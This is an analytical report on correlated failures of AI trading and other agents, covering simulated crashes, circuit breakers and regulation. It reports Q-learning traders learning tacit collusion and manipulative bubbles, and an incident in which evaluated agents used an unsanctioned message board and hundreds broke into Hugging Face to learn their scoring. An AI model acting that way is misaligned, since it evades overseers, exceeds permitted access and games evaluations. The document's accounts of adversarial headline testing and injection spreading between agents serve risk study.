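In all of these experiments, the agents respond badly to a disturbance they didn't cause. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji study trading programs that cause the disturbance themselves because they profit from it. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein 2026) describes two of their simulations. The programs use Q-learning, not language models. Each program keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation, experiments occasionally, and updates the table with the results.

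In the first simulation, several programs received information about an asset's value. If they all traded on it aggressively, they would compete away each other's profits. Under a wide range of conditions, they learned to hold back, as a cartel would, without communicating. When the market had little random noise, they held back because they had learned that aggressive trading provoked the others to retaliate. When it was very noisy, they learned to avoid aggressive trading altogether after a few bad results, which Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity". In both cases, the market was less liquid and prices contained less information.

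The second simulation produces something closer to a crash. The programs can now plan ahead, and some of the other investors follow trends, buying when the price rises and selling when it falls. In an invented example, good news raises a share's value from $100 to $105. The programs buy together until the price reaches $110. Trend followers then push the price to $120, and the programs sell to them before it drops back to $105. In slides on the same research, Goldstein (2026) calls the end of this pattern a "crash-like reversal".

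*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) gives two reasons why such a scheme should break down. Once the bubble is large, the speculators no longer have an incentive to follow the scheme. If no large bubble forms, they have little way to punish a cheater. The programs nevertheless discovered trading rules, based on price thresholds, that sustained the scheme. They converged on the scheme when trend-following was strong.

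This danger differs from a shared mistake because each program is making money for its owner. Auditors who looked only for correlated errors could miss it.

Language-model agents might not learn to do the same. In *Ex Machina*, a working paper on AI and financial stability, simulated investors decide whether to pull their money out of a mutual fund, knowing that withdrawals by others could hurt those who stay. Q-learning investors coordinated with one another but often withdrew too early, which made the fund more fragile. Language-model investors came closer to what economic theory predicts, and their differing beliefs made them coordinate less.

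Goldstein argues that such experiments should carry over to real markets better than experiments on people do, because AI agents cannot tell a laboratory from the real world. This is plausible for Q-learning programs but less safe to assume for language models, since Gemini responded quite differently to a replay of 2013 than to the same story with one name removed. The simulated market also has to resemble a real one, whether the traders are people or AI agents.

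### What the researchers built in

The simulations broadly show that agents with accurate information can trade in large numbers without destabilising prices, and often improve them. Agents destabilise prices when they all act on the same false input, or when they sell because prices are falling or volatile. In both cases, more agents do more harm, especially if their orders arrive close together.

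Several of the most quotable results follow fairly directly from the simulations' settings. It takes 200 to 300 agents to crash Wang and Saxena's market, but that number would change if each agent held 100 shares or if the value traders bought more eagerly. Kohli's tail losses grow roughly with the square root of the agents' share because Kohli assumed a square-root rule for price impact. The same assumption accounts for much of the small apparent advantage of concentrated providers, which was no longer distinguishable from zero when Kohli made price impact proportional. Dou, Goldstein and Ji's speculators need trend followers to exploit, and the researchers included trend followers in the model.

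The language models' own decisions are better evidence, because Wang and Saxena did not specify them. Models from three companies sold everything on an unsourced report without being told to. But each model had to answer from a single snapshot of the market. An agent that could search for a second report before trading might behave more like Luna did with the Pentagon hoax.

All three markets also largely leave out the withdrawal of buyers that made the 2010 and 2016 crashes so severe. Ross and colleagues' market maker never stops quoting. Wang and Saxena's value traders know that the share is worth $100 and never become too afraid to buy, although price impact grows under stress. In Kohli's market, liquidity thins when volatility rises but keeps refilling. Real crashes could therefore be deeper than the simulated ones. They could also be shallower, because professional traders who had learned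 how the agents behave might keep cash ready to buy from them.

Central banks are building a simulated market in *Project Logos* (2026), a joint effort by the BIS, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project aims to compare, under the same conditions, portfolio managers that follow rules with ones that run on language models. This would test whether rule-following agents like Kohli's are a fair stand-in for language-model agents. The project began in June 2026, and the central banks have not yet published results.

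## How far does the comparison with flash crashes hold for AI agents?

A few hundred simulated agents can crash the price of a simulated share. Whether real agents could do the same depends on how quickly they trade, who takes the other side and how much money they control. Critics of the comparison object on each of these points, and also on the history.

### The inquiries did not blame similar models

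Official investigators blamed the crashes of 2010 and 2016 mainly on a loss of liquidity, badly designed orders and selling that triggered more selling. They did not establish that similar models caused those crashes or the 2014 rally. A critic can fairly say that citing these episodes as examples of monoculture misreads them.

The investigators' trade records could hardly have revealed similar models, but that only explains why the evidence is missing. More importantly, thin liquidity and similar behaviour are compatible explanations, because a market is thin or deep relative to how much people want to sell at one time. If a thousand agents sell together, a market that could easily have absorbed any one of them is too thin for all of them, as happened to the portfolio insurers in October 1987.

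The objection still defeats the usual version of the argument, for which the events of 1987 and 2007 would be better evidence. The flash crashes mainly show what happens when heavy selling reaches a market whose buyers are free to leave.

### Minutes instead of milliseconds

A high-frequency trading program can respond to a price within milliseconds, while an agent that reads the news, consults a language model and decides may need several minutes. In the 2016 flash crash, sterling reached its low in about 40 seconds, so an agent of this kind would have missed the entire fall.

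Slow agents can still cause a crash of their own, as the simulated ones did when they made decisions only every four minutes. An agent can also set up its sales in advance, by leaving a stop-loss order with a broker or writing a simple program that trades by a fixed rule. Thousands of agents might make the same choice over several days, and the resulting sales could all happen within a second.

AI agents' slowness would protect the market if it spread their orders out, and that depends a good deal on how companies design their products. Robinhood (2026), a US brokerage popular with private investors, plans a feature called Loops, standing instructions that an agent carries out repeatedly. In one of its examples, a Loop checks the market every morning and trades if certain conditions are met. If thousands of customers copy that example, their agents will look at the same prices at about the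 same time.

Another of Robinhood's examples is a strategy that runs overnight while the customer sleeps. The company also plans to let customers trade some shares at weekends, if regulators agree. Few people trade at those hours, which is partly why sterling was vulnerable shortly after midnight in London.

Robinhood's agents ask the customer to approve each trade unless the customer turns this setting off. Waiting for approval probably spreads orders out more than a slow model does, because people check their phones at different times. The objection about speed therefore holds for crashes that last seconds, but it is little reassurance about crashes that last ten minutes or a day.

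### Who would buy?

The three flash crashes reversed quickly because people who thought the price was wrong had the money to act on that opinion. An optimist would expect the same with AI agents, because if they sell a good share too cheaply, someone else can make money by buying it.

This works only if the buyers judge the situation differently from the sellers. Suppose the pension funds and private savers who now wait to buy cheap shares hand their money to agents that run on the same models and read the same news as the selling agents. A false report would then reach both groups, and some of the expected buyers would hold back or sell.

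The settings of Wang and Saxena's simulated market allow a rough estimate of the effect. After a fake headline, value traders can buy as much as 400 agents sell once the price has fallen by $5.83. If half of the value traders let agents manage their money, and those agents did not trade, the price would have to fall by $11.67 to attract the same amount of buying. If those agents also sold, the price would fall further.

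Language-model agents might be among the buyers, as Zhang's optimistic models and the well-informed agents in the simulation by Ross and colleagues suggest. Shared models can therefore produce a crowd of buyers as easily as a crowd of sellers, but the same agents would form either crowd, depending on what they had just read.

A quick rebound seems likely as long as people, or agents that check reports independently, control much of the money. But prices don't always rebound after a crash, and in 1987 they stayed down.

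### People herd too

In 2000, a fake press release about the technology company Emulex wiped $2.2 billion off its value in 16 minutes, according to Wang and Saxena. No language model was involved, but when the researchers showed the same release to three current models, all three sold. On this evidence, the models handle a fake release no better than the traders of 2000 did, though not obviously worse.

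AI agents should be compared with the people they replace, not with an ideal population of independent thinkers. In the Federal Reserve experiment, the models did better than finance professionals on one kind of herding. But most researchers who measured how closely models' errors match did not give the same questions to a group of people, so it is hard to know how much of the correlation is specific to AI.

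Two differences don't depend on that missing number. A company can change the model behind a million agents with one update, while nobody can change how a million investors think overnight. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, a bad update or outside software that someone has tampered with acts as a common shock, and nothing the agents do affects when it comes.

The other difference is that someone may attack the agents on purpose. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, a monoculture becomes a more attractive target as it grows if the attacker's gain rises with the number of agents while the cost of the attack stays the same. These conditions seem realistic for false news. An attacker could privately test hundreds of invented headlines on an AI model, find one that reliably makes it sell, and publish only that one, whereas a fraudster can't test headlines this way on a pension fund manager. Nagaraj and Lee's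 model does not show how often such attacks would occur.

Replacing people with agents might therefore make everyday herding rarer and population-wide failures more likely. That combination is plausible, but no one has observed it yet.

### How much money do agents control?

AI agents have so far had access to only small sums. Robinhood began letting customers connect their own AI agents to its platform in May 2026, and by late September more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents to trade in. On the company's earnings call a month later, chief executive Vlad Tenev said these accounts held more than $250 million, according to a Chinese transcript, 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That was about 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion customers had on the platform.

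| | Amount | Compared with Robinhood's agentic accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Shares held by 400 agents in Wang and Saxena's simulation | $12 million | 5% |
| Shares held by 1,500 such agents | $45 million | 18% |
| Robinhood's agentic accounts, October 2026 | Over $250 million | |
| Mutual fund group's futures sale, 6 May 2010 | $4.1 billion | 16 times as much |
| All customers' assets at Robinhood | Nearly $400 billion | 1,600 times as much |

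The table also shows that matching the simulated crashes would take many more Robinhood accounts than Wang and Saxena's comparison can suggest. The 1,500 agents that crashed a fairly deep simulated market are equal in number to only 1% of Robinhood's agentic accounts, but each held $30,000 of a single share, whereas the average Robinhood account holds roughly $1,700 in total. To match the 400 agents that crashed the shallower market, some 7,000 average accounts would have to put all their money into the same thinly traded share and then all sell it within a few minutes.

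Robinhood says that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day, which presumably includes looking up prices. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported instead that agents were transacting on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. That works out at about 200 times a day per account, which is believable for look-ups but implausible for trades.

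In late September Robinhood announced agents that work inside its own app, so customers no longer need technical knowledge. Roberts reports that the company is offering them to its roughly 29 million customers. In the demonstration Roberts saw, the customer chose among three models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. One of the OpenAI models is free until the end of the year, which gives customers a reason to pick the same one. The agents also have the same market data by default, though customers can pay for more. One paid service looks for shares that people are starting to discuss on social media, and a hoax could reach many agents at once through a service like that.

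It is less clear how much these agents do on their own, because Robinhood has not published how many customers let them trade without approving each trade. Each agent can spend only the money in its own account. Pulse 2.0's *Robinhood Launches Agentic Trading And AI Credit Card* notes that Robinhood does not supervise or audit outside agents, so customers who connect one are responsible for monitoring it.

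Many financial firms are interested in AI agents but seem to give them limited autonomy. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) draws on a survey run from October 2025 to January 2026, according to Digital Today. More than 80% of the firms used AI in some way and 52% were already experimenting with agentic AI, Retail Banker International reports. But "experimenting" can mean a small trial with a person checking every step, and SME Finance Forum's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) describes AI use as concentrated in firms' internal operations. The 52% would include a bank that uses an agent only to sort documents, which poses no danger to share prices.

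Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England described trading firms similarly in her June speech *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). She said they mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, "but that could change quickly". Research still carries some risk, since analysts at many firms could get the same wrong answer from their agents. But people would still decide whether to trade on it, and they would not all decide in the same minute.

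The objection is right for now. Robinhood's agentic accounts hold about a sixteenth of the value of the futures that one mutual fund group sold on 6 May 2010. Small companies' shares are more exposed, because a few million dollars can move their prices. Known totals are also incomplete, because hedge funds and trading firms don't publish how much money their agents control.

The figures could go out of date quickly. Robinhood had no agentic accounts before May, and Tenev told investors that use of them was accelerating, though as chief executive he has an incentive to emphasize growth. Wang and Saxena report that in June, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, 13 questions about AI agents at brokerages, including whether the agents might make correlated trades.

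### An unconfirmed "Agent Flash Crash"

There appears to be no confirmed case of AI agents crashing a market. The most detailed claim of one is *AI Agents Cause First Major Financial Trading Incident*, published by CallSphere, a company that sells AI voice agents. In this account, at least 23 trading agents at six firms reacted to an analyst's downgrade of three chip companies on 11 March 2026. Other agents sold because prices were falling, market makers withdrew, and the S&P 500 fell 2.3% in 47 seconds before recovering. CallSphere attributes the findings to the SEC.

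Several details in CallSphere's account can't be right. A 2.3% fall in the S&P 500 would erase more than $1 trillion, but CallSphere puts the loss at about $500 million. It names Caroline Crenshaw as the SEC's chair that March, although Atkins had taken the job in 2025 and still held it in June 2026. It also blames the 2010 crash on a single spoofing program, which no official investigation has done.

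People who had good reason to mention such a crash did not. Three months after the supposed event, Breeden spoke about agents amplifying market stress as something that could happen. Six months after it, Roberts presented agents moving in and out of an asset together as a hypothetical. Wang and Saxena list reasons to worry about trading agents in their introduction, and use the 2010 flash crash as their example of a crash.

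The story should therefore carry no weight as evidence. It is easy to believe because it closely matches the theory, in which a common shock is followed by feedback selling and then a withdrawal of buyers.

### What changes outside markets?

The fourth premise of the argument from flash crashes is that the mechanism carries over to other settings where people deploy agents. A market has a visible price that can spread selling, a limited number of waiting buyers, and low prices that attract new buyers. Other settings may lack one or more of these features.

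Wang and Saxena extend their analysis to agents in healthcare, law and software, and argue that the properties that make a compromised agent harmful, such as irreversible actions and close links to other participants, are strongest in markets. If they are right, evidence from markets will tend to overstate the danger elsewhere. The point about links is convincing, since every trade in a share affects everyone who holds it. The point about irreversibility is weaker, because exchanges cancelled thousands of trades after the 2010 crash, while a hospital can't undo an operation.

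### One faulty file

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its software. In its root cause analysis the following month, CrowdStrike explained that the update referred to 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing one, it crashed the computer. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed, which was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many of them belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals.

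This was an almost purely correlated failure. Each computer crashed because of the file it had received, and would have crashed even if every other computer had been working. There was no equivalent of a falling price to spread the failure, so only computers that had received the file could crash. The knock-on effects on people, such as missed flights, came from services that depended on those computers.

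The outage also had no equivalent of the bargain hunters who end a flash crash. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many crashed machines could not stay on long enough to download the fix, so staff had to repair them by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

No AI agent made a decision in this failure. Identical copies of an ordinary program always respond to the same file in the same way, while copies of a language model vary somewhat. The outage is therefore good evidence about the danger of updating many organisations at once, but it provides little evidence about how alike agents' judgements are. Breeden cites it as a case where patching itself caused disruption, and argues that authorities should consider simultaneous trouble at many firms more likely than they had assumed.

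A faulty update to an AI model would be easier to reverse, because most agents use a model that runs on its provider's computers. The provider could restore the old version for every customer at once, but it could not take back payments the agents had already made.

### Agents with a message board

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test of the agents' cybersecurity skills. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluators scored the test.

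This is probably the best-documented case of many AI agents doing the same harmful thing at the same time. Some agents might have found the same opening and attacked even without the message board because they were alike, and those would be cases of independent likeness. Others may have joined only because they read about the attack there, which is contagion. We can't tell from the number of participants how many agents belong in each group.

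Both explanations are probably partly true. Agents with similar training and the same kind of task are likely to find the same suggestion appealing. But similarity alone did not determine whether an agent took part, since at least 500 of the agents that communicated did not.

Agents could both read the board and add to it, so, as with a market price, what one agent did could influence the rest. But when a share price falls, it attracts buyers, who counteract the fall. Nothing comparable makes an attack less attractive as more agents join. The agents were also working together, whereas the traders of 2010 were reacting to strangers' orders and had no common plan. Because of these differences, the incident is better evidence about coordination among agents than about flash crashes.

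Wang and Saxena make a related calculation about malicious instructions, which can spread between agents that share a weakness and a channel, even if no market price connects them. An outbreak grows if each compromised agent compromises more than one other on average. If ten agents read the channel, an attack has to succeed only slightly more than one time in ten. Wang and Saxena calculate from published success rates that one compromised agent could start an outbreak in such a channel, even if all ten readers ran on the most resistant leading model tested.

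### The same applicant, rejected everywhere

Shared algorithms can also do harm without a shock or contagion. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan show this for hiring in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). In their model, two firms choose from the same applicants, one after the other in random order. Each firm can rank the applicants using its own recruiters or an algorithm available to both firms. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that both firms may choose the algorithm because it is more accurate, yet hire worse people overall than if both had used their recruiters.

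A small example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose there are three applicants, one of them clearly the best, and the rankings are this accurate:

| Where the ranking puts the best applicant | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm's own recruiters | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Shared algorithm | 60% | 20% | 20% |

If both firms use the algorithm, one hires the applicant it ranks first and the other hires the applicant it ranks second. One of them therefore gets the best applicant 80% of the time. If both rely on their own recruiters, the firm that chooses first gets the best applicant 50% of the time. When that firm misses, the other firm uses its own recruiters' ranking and gets the best applicant 65% of the time. This happens if its recruiters ranked the best applicant first, or second behind the person who has just taken the other job. One of the two firms therefore gets the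 best applicant 50% + 0.5 × 65%, or 82.5%, of the time.

Neither firm has a reason to give up the algorithm, though. If its rival uses the algorithm, a firm gets the best applicant 40% of the time by using it too and 38% of the time with its own recruiters. If the rival relies on recruiters, the algorithm has a larger advantage, 47.5% to about 41%. The overall loss is small in this example, and a better algorithm would remove it. If the algorithm ranked the best applicant first or second 90% of the time, using it would benefit the firms collectively as well as individually.

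*Picking on the Same Person* (2022), by Rishi Bommasani, Kathleen Creel and colleagues, compares the share of people whom every system fails with the share expected if the systems failed independently. For example, if two employers each wrongly reject 10% of applicants, independent mistakes would leave 1% rejected by both. If the real figure is 4%, shared mistakes have quadrupled the number of people wrongly rejected by both.

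In their experiments, training systems on the same data reliably made such failures more common. Building systems on the same foundation model gave mixed results, which depended heavily on how the developers adapted the model to each task. So a shared foundation model does not by itself guarantee that the same people get bad outcomes from every system. The later hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues may point to a larger effect.

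Harm of this kind lacks most of the chain reaction that makes a flash crash fast. One firm's rejection does not usually cause another's, although a long gap in someone's employment may eventually count against them. It also lacks the quick correction that makes a flash crash short. An employer who used a different method could profit by hiring good applicants whom everyone else had overlooked, much as a bargain hunter buys a cheap share. But employers cannot see which rejected applicants were good, whereas any trader can see that a share price has collapsed.

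| | Flash crash | CrowdStrike outage | Hugging Face incident | Hiring with a shared algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the participants shared | Prices and some selling rules; similar models not established | The same program and file | A developer and a similar task | An algorithm or training data |
| How one failure led to others | Through the price | Hardly at all | Probably through the message board | Hardly at all |
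| Limited resource that ran out | Waiting buy orders | None | None | Job openings, but not because of the errors |
| What drew in help | Low prices attracted buyers | Nothing; staff made repairs | Nothing comparable to a low price | Nothing; overlooked applicants are hard to spot |

### Shortages without a price

Some uses of agents outside financial markets, such as shopping, could have the feedback of a flash crash without its quick recovery. Breeden observes that consumers have mostly used agents for recommendations and still make the payment themselves, but that companies are working to automate payment, so that a person could ask an agent to "refill my fridge". In May, Robinhood (2026) began letting customers' agents buy things with a credit card.

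If a false report of a milk shortage reached a million shopping agents told to keep the fridge full, many of them might order extra. The shops' websites would soon show milk as out of stock, and agents that had never read the report would then have a good reason to order it wherever they could. The feedback is the same as in a flash crash, except that empty shelves lead to more buying, whereas a falling price leads to more selling.

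The recovery would probably be slower than in a financial market, where a rush to buy pushes up the price within seconds and the higher price attracts sellers. Supermarkets seldom change the price of milk that quickly, so the shortage would last until the next deliveries arrived or the agents' owners noticed that they had too much milk.

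## Which safeguards limit correlated failure, and on what evidence?

A supermarket could contain much of the milk shortage by limiting each customer to two cartons. The limit would work whichever model the shopping agents ran on, and the supermarket would not need to know why they all wanted milk. Stock exchanges have had crude rules of this kind since the crash of 1987.

### Pausing the market

A circuit breaker is a rule that pauses trading when prices move too far too fast. Under the current US version, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and stops again if the fall reaches 13%. Neither pause applies after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. On 6 May 2010, when the first threshold was still a 10% fall in the Dow, the S&P 500 fell to more than 8% below the previous close, so today's rule would have stopped trading.

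The first pauses under the current rule came on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as the Covid pandemic spread. No fall reached 13%, but on three of the four days shares closed below the level that had triggered the pause. A pause gives people time to check the news and find cash, and the news that month was bad. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the pauses had worked as intended, and found no sign that traders had rushed to sell as prices neared the threshold. However, the group was judging its own members' system, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the pauses.

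China had a much worse experience with its new circuit breaker in January 2016, which paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. The market closed early on two of the rule's first four trading days, and regulators then suspended the rule. The thresholds were so close together that investors had good reason to sell after the pause, before the market closed and they no longer could.

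A market-wide rule does nothing about a collapse in one share, so US exchanges also use Limit Up-Limit Down, which they introduced in 2013 in response to the 2010 flash crash. It prevents trades outside a band around the share's average price over the previous five minutes, usually 5% either side for large companies and 10% for most others. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

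This rule was severely tested on 24 August 2015, when heavy selling at the opening pushed the S&P 500 down about 5% within minutes. The fall was too small to trigger a market-wide pause, but trading paused 1,278 times in 471 individual shares and exchange-traded funds, most of them funds. Arbitrageurs can't keep a fund's price in line with the shares it holds while either is paused, and some funds traded far below the value of their shares. The pauses interfered with one another, much as the futures pause may have done in sterling in 2016. The exchanges later changed how trading resumes after a pause.

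Wang and Saxena added Limit Up-Limit Down to their simulated market, but it did not pause trading in any of the 300 runs with a fake headline and 200 or 400 agents. The agents sell over about four minutes, so the average price that sets the band falls too. Suppose a share falls steadily from $100 to $92 in four minutes. Its average over the last five minutes is then $96.80, and the lower edge of the band, 5% below that average, is $91.96, so the price is still just inside. If the share had fallen that far in one minute, the average would have been $99.20 and the edge $94.24, so the price would have hit the band before reaching $92.

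The rule did better against the faster simulated crash, which began outside the agents. Trading paused about twice per run, and 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the fall to 12.9%, compared with 17.3% without the rule.

Real exchanges update the average less often than the simulation does, so the real band would trail the price a little more and might catch some of the headline crashes. But the simulated market is only about as deep as that for a thinly traded share, and many such shares have the wider 10% band, which would probably miss those crashes.

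### Stopping the agent

Wang and Saxena also tested controls on the agents themselves. The first automatically halts an agent's new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall in the price. Ordinary software monitors the price and imposes the halt, so it isn't delayed by the minutes a language model would take to decide. The second caps each agent at 300 shares and stops it from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position. The third lets an agent act on a headline only if another source confirms it.

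The table shows the average deepest fall in the price with 400 DeepSeek agents:

| Control | Fake headline | Smaller outside sale | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Limit Up-Limit Down only | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Position and loss limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
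| Second source for news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Halt, limits and second source | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The halt works against all three shocks because it responds to the falling price, whatever the cause. The loss limit acts a little late after a headline because agents can sell before any of them has lost 3%, and 6% of headline runs with the loss limit still crashed.

The result for the second source follows from the set-up, because the researchers gave the fake headline no second source. In reality, a second outlet may copy a fake story. When the check failed for half of the 400 agents, 88% of runs crashed, but none did if the agents also had the halt and the limits. Checking only who published a story would help even less, because the real hoaxes that Wang and Saxena replayed came from a hacked news agency account, fake verified accounts and a press-release service, all of which looked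 legitimate.

Two or three sales close together are enough to trigger the halt. It takes effect when the price falls within a minute by more than three standard deviations of its movement in a calm market. With the simulation's settings, that is roughly 20 cents on a $100 share, and one agent's sale of 300 shares moves the price 12 cents.

The halt is so sensitive that 400 Gemini agents set it off 2.4 times on average in a calm hour, which would keep them from trading for about 24 minutes. DeepSeek agents set it off 0.6 times. Raising the threshold to five standard deviations reduced these averages to 1.5 and 0.2. Combined with the limits, this threshold still kept the fall in every shock within 1.5 percentage points of the fall without agents. Real shares often move 0.2% in a minute, so a broker would probably need an even looser threshold, and the simulation doesn't show how well that would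 work.

Voluntary adoption might not be enough either. If only half of the 400 agents had these controls, the other 200 could still crash the market on their own in about nine runs out of ten.

### Why selling at a loss made things worse

When Wang and Saxena tried a stop-loss order at the same 3% threshold as the loss limit, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, even though the two safeguards seem to do much the same job.

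The market's settings explain why. Each agent holds 300 shares, and most bought at about the same price, so their stop-loss orders take effect at nearly the same moment. Together they sell up to 120,000 shares. In a calm market, each share sold lowers the price by $0.0004, so selling 120,000 lowers it by $48. The impact grows as the market becomes more volatile. An agent that only stops trading adds nothing to feedback selling. The halt did not prevent the collapse in the 2010-sized crash because the stop-loss sales bypassed it.

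The 50 runs that escaped were probably those with Luna agents and the smaller outside sale. Price changes alone do not make Luna sell, so the price would have fallen only about 2.6%, short of the 3% threshold.

The simulated collapse is close to a worst case, because real investors buy at different prices and choose different thresholds, which would spread out their sales. Still, the designer of a safeguard for thousands of similar agents should prefer one that stops them from trading to one that makes them sell.

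Stopping also leaves the owner holding a falling share, which could be expensive if the bad news is true. But in a test where the share really lost 8% of its value, the halt and limits kept the final price within 0.1% of the new value. Without them, investors ended up 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had held their shares. The simulated share, however, lost value only once and then settled. If a company were heading for bankruptcy, a stopped agent would not help its owner until a person stepped in.

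### Spreading the selling out

Some safeguards let agents sell but prevent them from all selling at once. Kohli tested several in the simulated market of automated portfolios, with agents managing 5% of it. The table shows how each changed the tail loss:

| Change | Effect on tail loss |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers instead of a few unequal ones | No measurable effect |
| Each sale spread over 5 days | −24% |
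| Each sale spread over 10 days | −36% |
| Clients' automatic selling rules varied | −52% |
| Limit on agents' combined trading | −35% |
| Sales over 5 days, varied rules and the trading limit together | −63% |
| Large random variations added to agents' opinions | +12% |

Varying the rules means clients' agents cut their holdings at different levels of volatility or loss, and measure volatility over different periods. The trading limit takes effect when agents' combined trades exceed 20% of normal daily volume, and then caps them at 10%. It was active on about 15% of days on its own, but on only 0.7% with the other two measures in place, because agents rarely sold enough at once to reach the 20% threshold.

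The combination reduced the tail loss by 59% to 70% in each of 14 alternative versions of the market. In the replay of the 2020 crash, with agents managing 10% of the market, it cut the extra fall they caused from 8.6 percentage points to 2.5, although the margin of error on the 2.5 is about as large as the estimate.

Adding random variation to agents' opinions to make them less alike backfired. At the highest setting, agents traded about ten times as much as before, and their clients were worse off by the equivalent of more than two percentage points a year.

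Kohli reports that the combination had no measurable cost to clients, but the estimates were too noisy to rule out a cost that clients would notice. Kohli's agents also never try to sell ahead of one another. In the crisis game that Danielsson and Uthemann analysed, late sellers get worse prices, so a firm that spread its sales over five days would be at a disadvantage if its rivals did not. Slow selling may therefore need a common rule rather than voluntary restraint.

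The trading limit is hard to apply in practice because no single company knows what all the agents are doing. Kohli suggests that each platform add up its clients' trades and contribute the sum to an encrypted total, with enough random noise to hide any individual. With ten million clients, the noise did not affect how well the limit worked. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise triggered the limit on an extra 23% of days and cut the benefit from 41% to 24%.

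Regulators could use the same totals as a warning. Across Kohli's 240 randomly configured markets, an index that combined agents' total trading with volatility and price impact explained 56% of the variation in later tail losses. But the index and the test markets share assumptions about how trades move prices, so the test favoured the index.

### Would more model providers help?

The most direct answer to monoculture is to use more models, but researchers disagree about how much this helps. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that the way to reduce system-wide risk is to limit shared dependence on any single foundation model before something goes wrong. Ross and colleagues doubt that diversification alone can remove the risk, and Kohli found that using more providers did not reduce market-wide selling.

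In Nagaraj and Lee's model, dividing the agents among several foundation models helps if each model has its own independent shocks. Take their example of a shock that has a 3% chance of adding 1 unit of harm per agent to the usual 0.15, and suppose each model serves an equal share of a very large number of agents:

| Number of models | Chance that at least one has a shock | Average harm in the worst 5% of cases |
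|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 6% | 0.66 |
| 10 | 26% | 0.32 |

Adding a second model reduces harm in the worst cases only a little, while using ten models cuts it by more than half. Average harm stays at 0.18 because shocks become more frequent as they become smaller.

Nagaraj and Lee also argue that monitoring and emergency halts cannot remove the risk of irreversible harm. This follows from their assumption that no review can intercept an irreversible action in time. That assumption may hold for an agent that deletes a hospital's only copy of its records, but it does not hold in Wang and Saxena's market, where the price takes minutes to fall and a halt can stop most of the selling.

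Ross and colleagues have doubts because models from different companies share errors. If one false report leads all ten models to the same error, they behave like a single model and the first row of the table applies. Variety still has some value, since averaging over many models in their experiment removed about half of the variance of the residuals.

Kohli's answer depends on the assumption that every provider's clients use the same mix of selling rules. Replacing today's concentrated consumer market with ten equal providers changed the tail loss by 0.2%, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. More providers also did little to stop agents from crowding into the same shares, but giving more weight to each client's circumstances reduced the resulting price distortions by about 15% among agents that traded heavily on their opinions. Variety among providers did limit the damage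 when bad information reached only one of them.

Much of the disagreement therefore arises because the researchers studied different shocks. Adding a second provider is a sensible way to protect against a bad update or an attack on the first. It offers little protection against a hoax that fools both providers' models, and none against a selling rule that clients of both use. Nagaraj and Lee expect firms to invest too little in protection, because part of the benefit goes to others whom a failure would have affected. This is a reasonable argument for regulation, but it doesn't show that regulators should focus on the number of models.

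### What regulators require and what they are considering

Trading rules already cover some of what AI agents do. Wang and Saxena explain that the SEC's Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with direct access to a market to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. The European Union's RTS 6 technical standards require firms that trade by algorithm to check orders before sending them and to have a kill switch that can cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders.

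| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US market-wide circuit breakers | In force | Falls in the whole stock market |
| Limit Up-Limit Down | In force | Sharp moves in one share |
| SEC Rule 15c3-5 | In force | Orders that pass through each broker |
| EU RTS 6 | In force | Each firm's trading algorithms |
| Financial Stability Board's 12 practices for AI | Guidance without legal force | Firms' management, testing and handling of incidents |
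| Market-wide kill switch or circuit breaker for AI agents | Under discussion | Many firms' agents together |
| Varied selling rules and limits on agents' combined trading | Researcher's proposal | Many firms' agents together |
| Less dependence on any single model | Researchers' proposal | Firms that share a model |

A rule also works only if firms follow it. Rule 15c3-5 was already in force when Knight Capital's software ran out of control in 2012, and the SEC fined the firm $12 million for breaking it.

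Another gap in the rules for brokers and trading firms is that they mostly apply to one firm or customer at a time. If 400 customers' agents each sell $30,000 of the same share, every order may be well within its limit even though the total is $12 million. The European rule applies to investment firms, so it probably covers a private customer's own agent only through the broker, if at all.

Academic designs for AI trading agents fall short even of the controls on individual firms. None of the 15 that Wang and Saxena reviewed describes a halt that works without the language model, and none of the seven with published code enforces a loss or position limit outside the model. QuantAgent's published code leaves out the risk-control agent that its paper describes. These are research prototypes that don't send orders to a broker, so commercial products may have better controls. But Wang and Saxena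 also cite a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting their failures.

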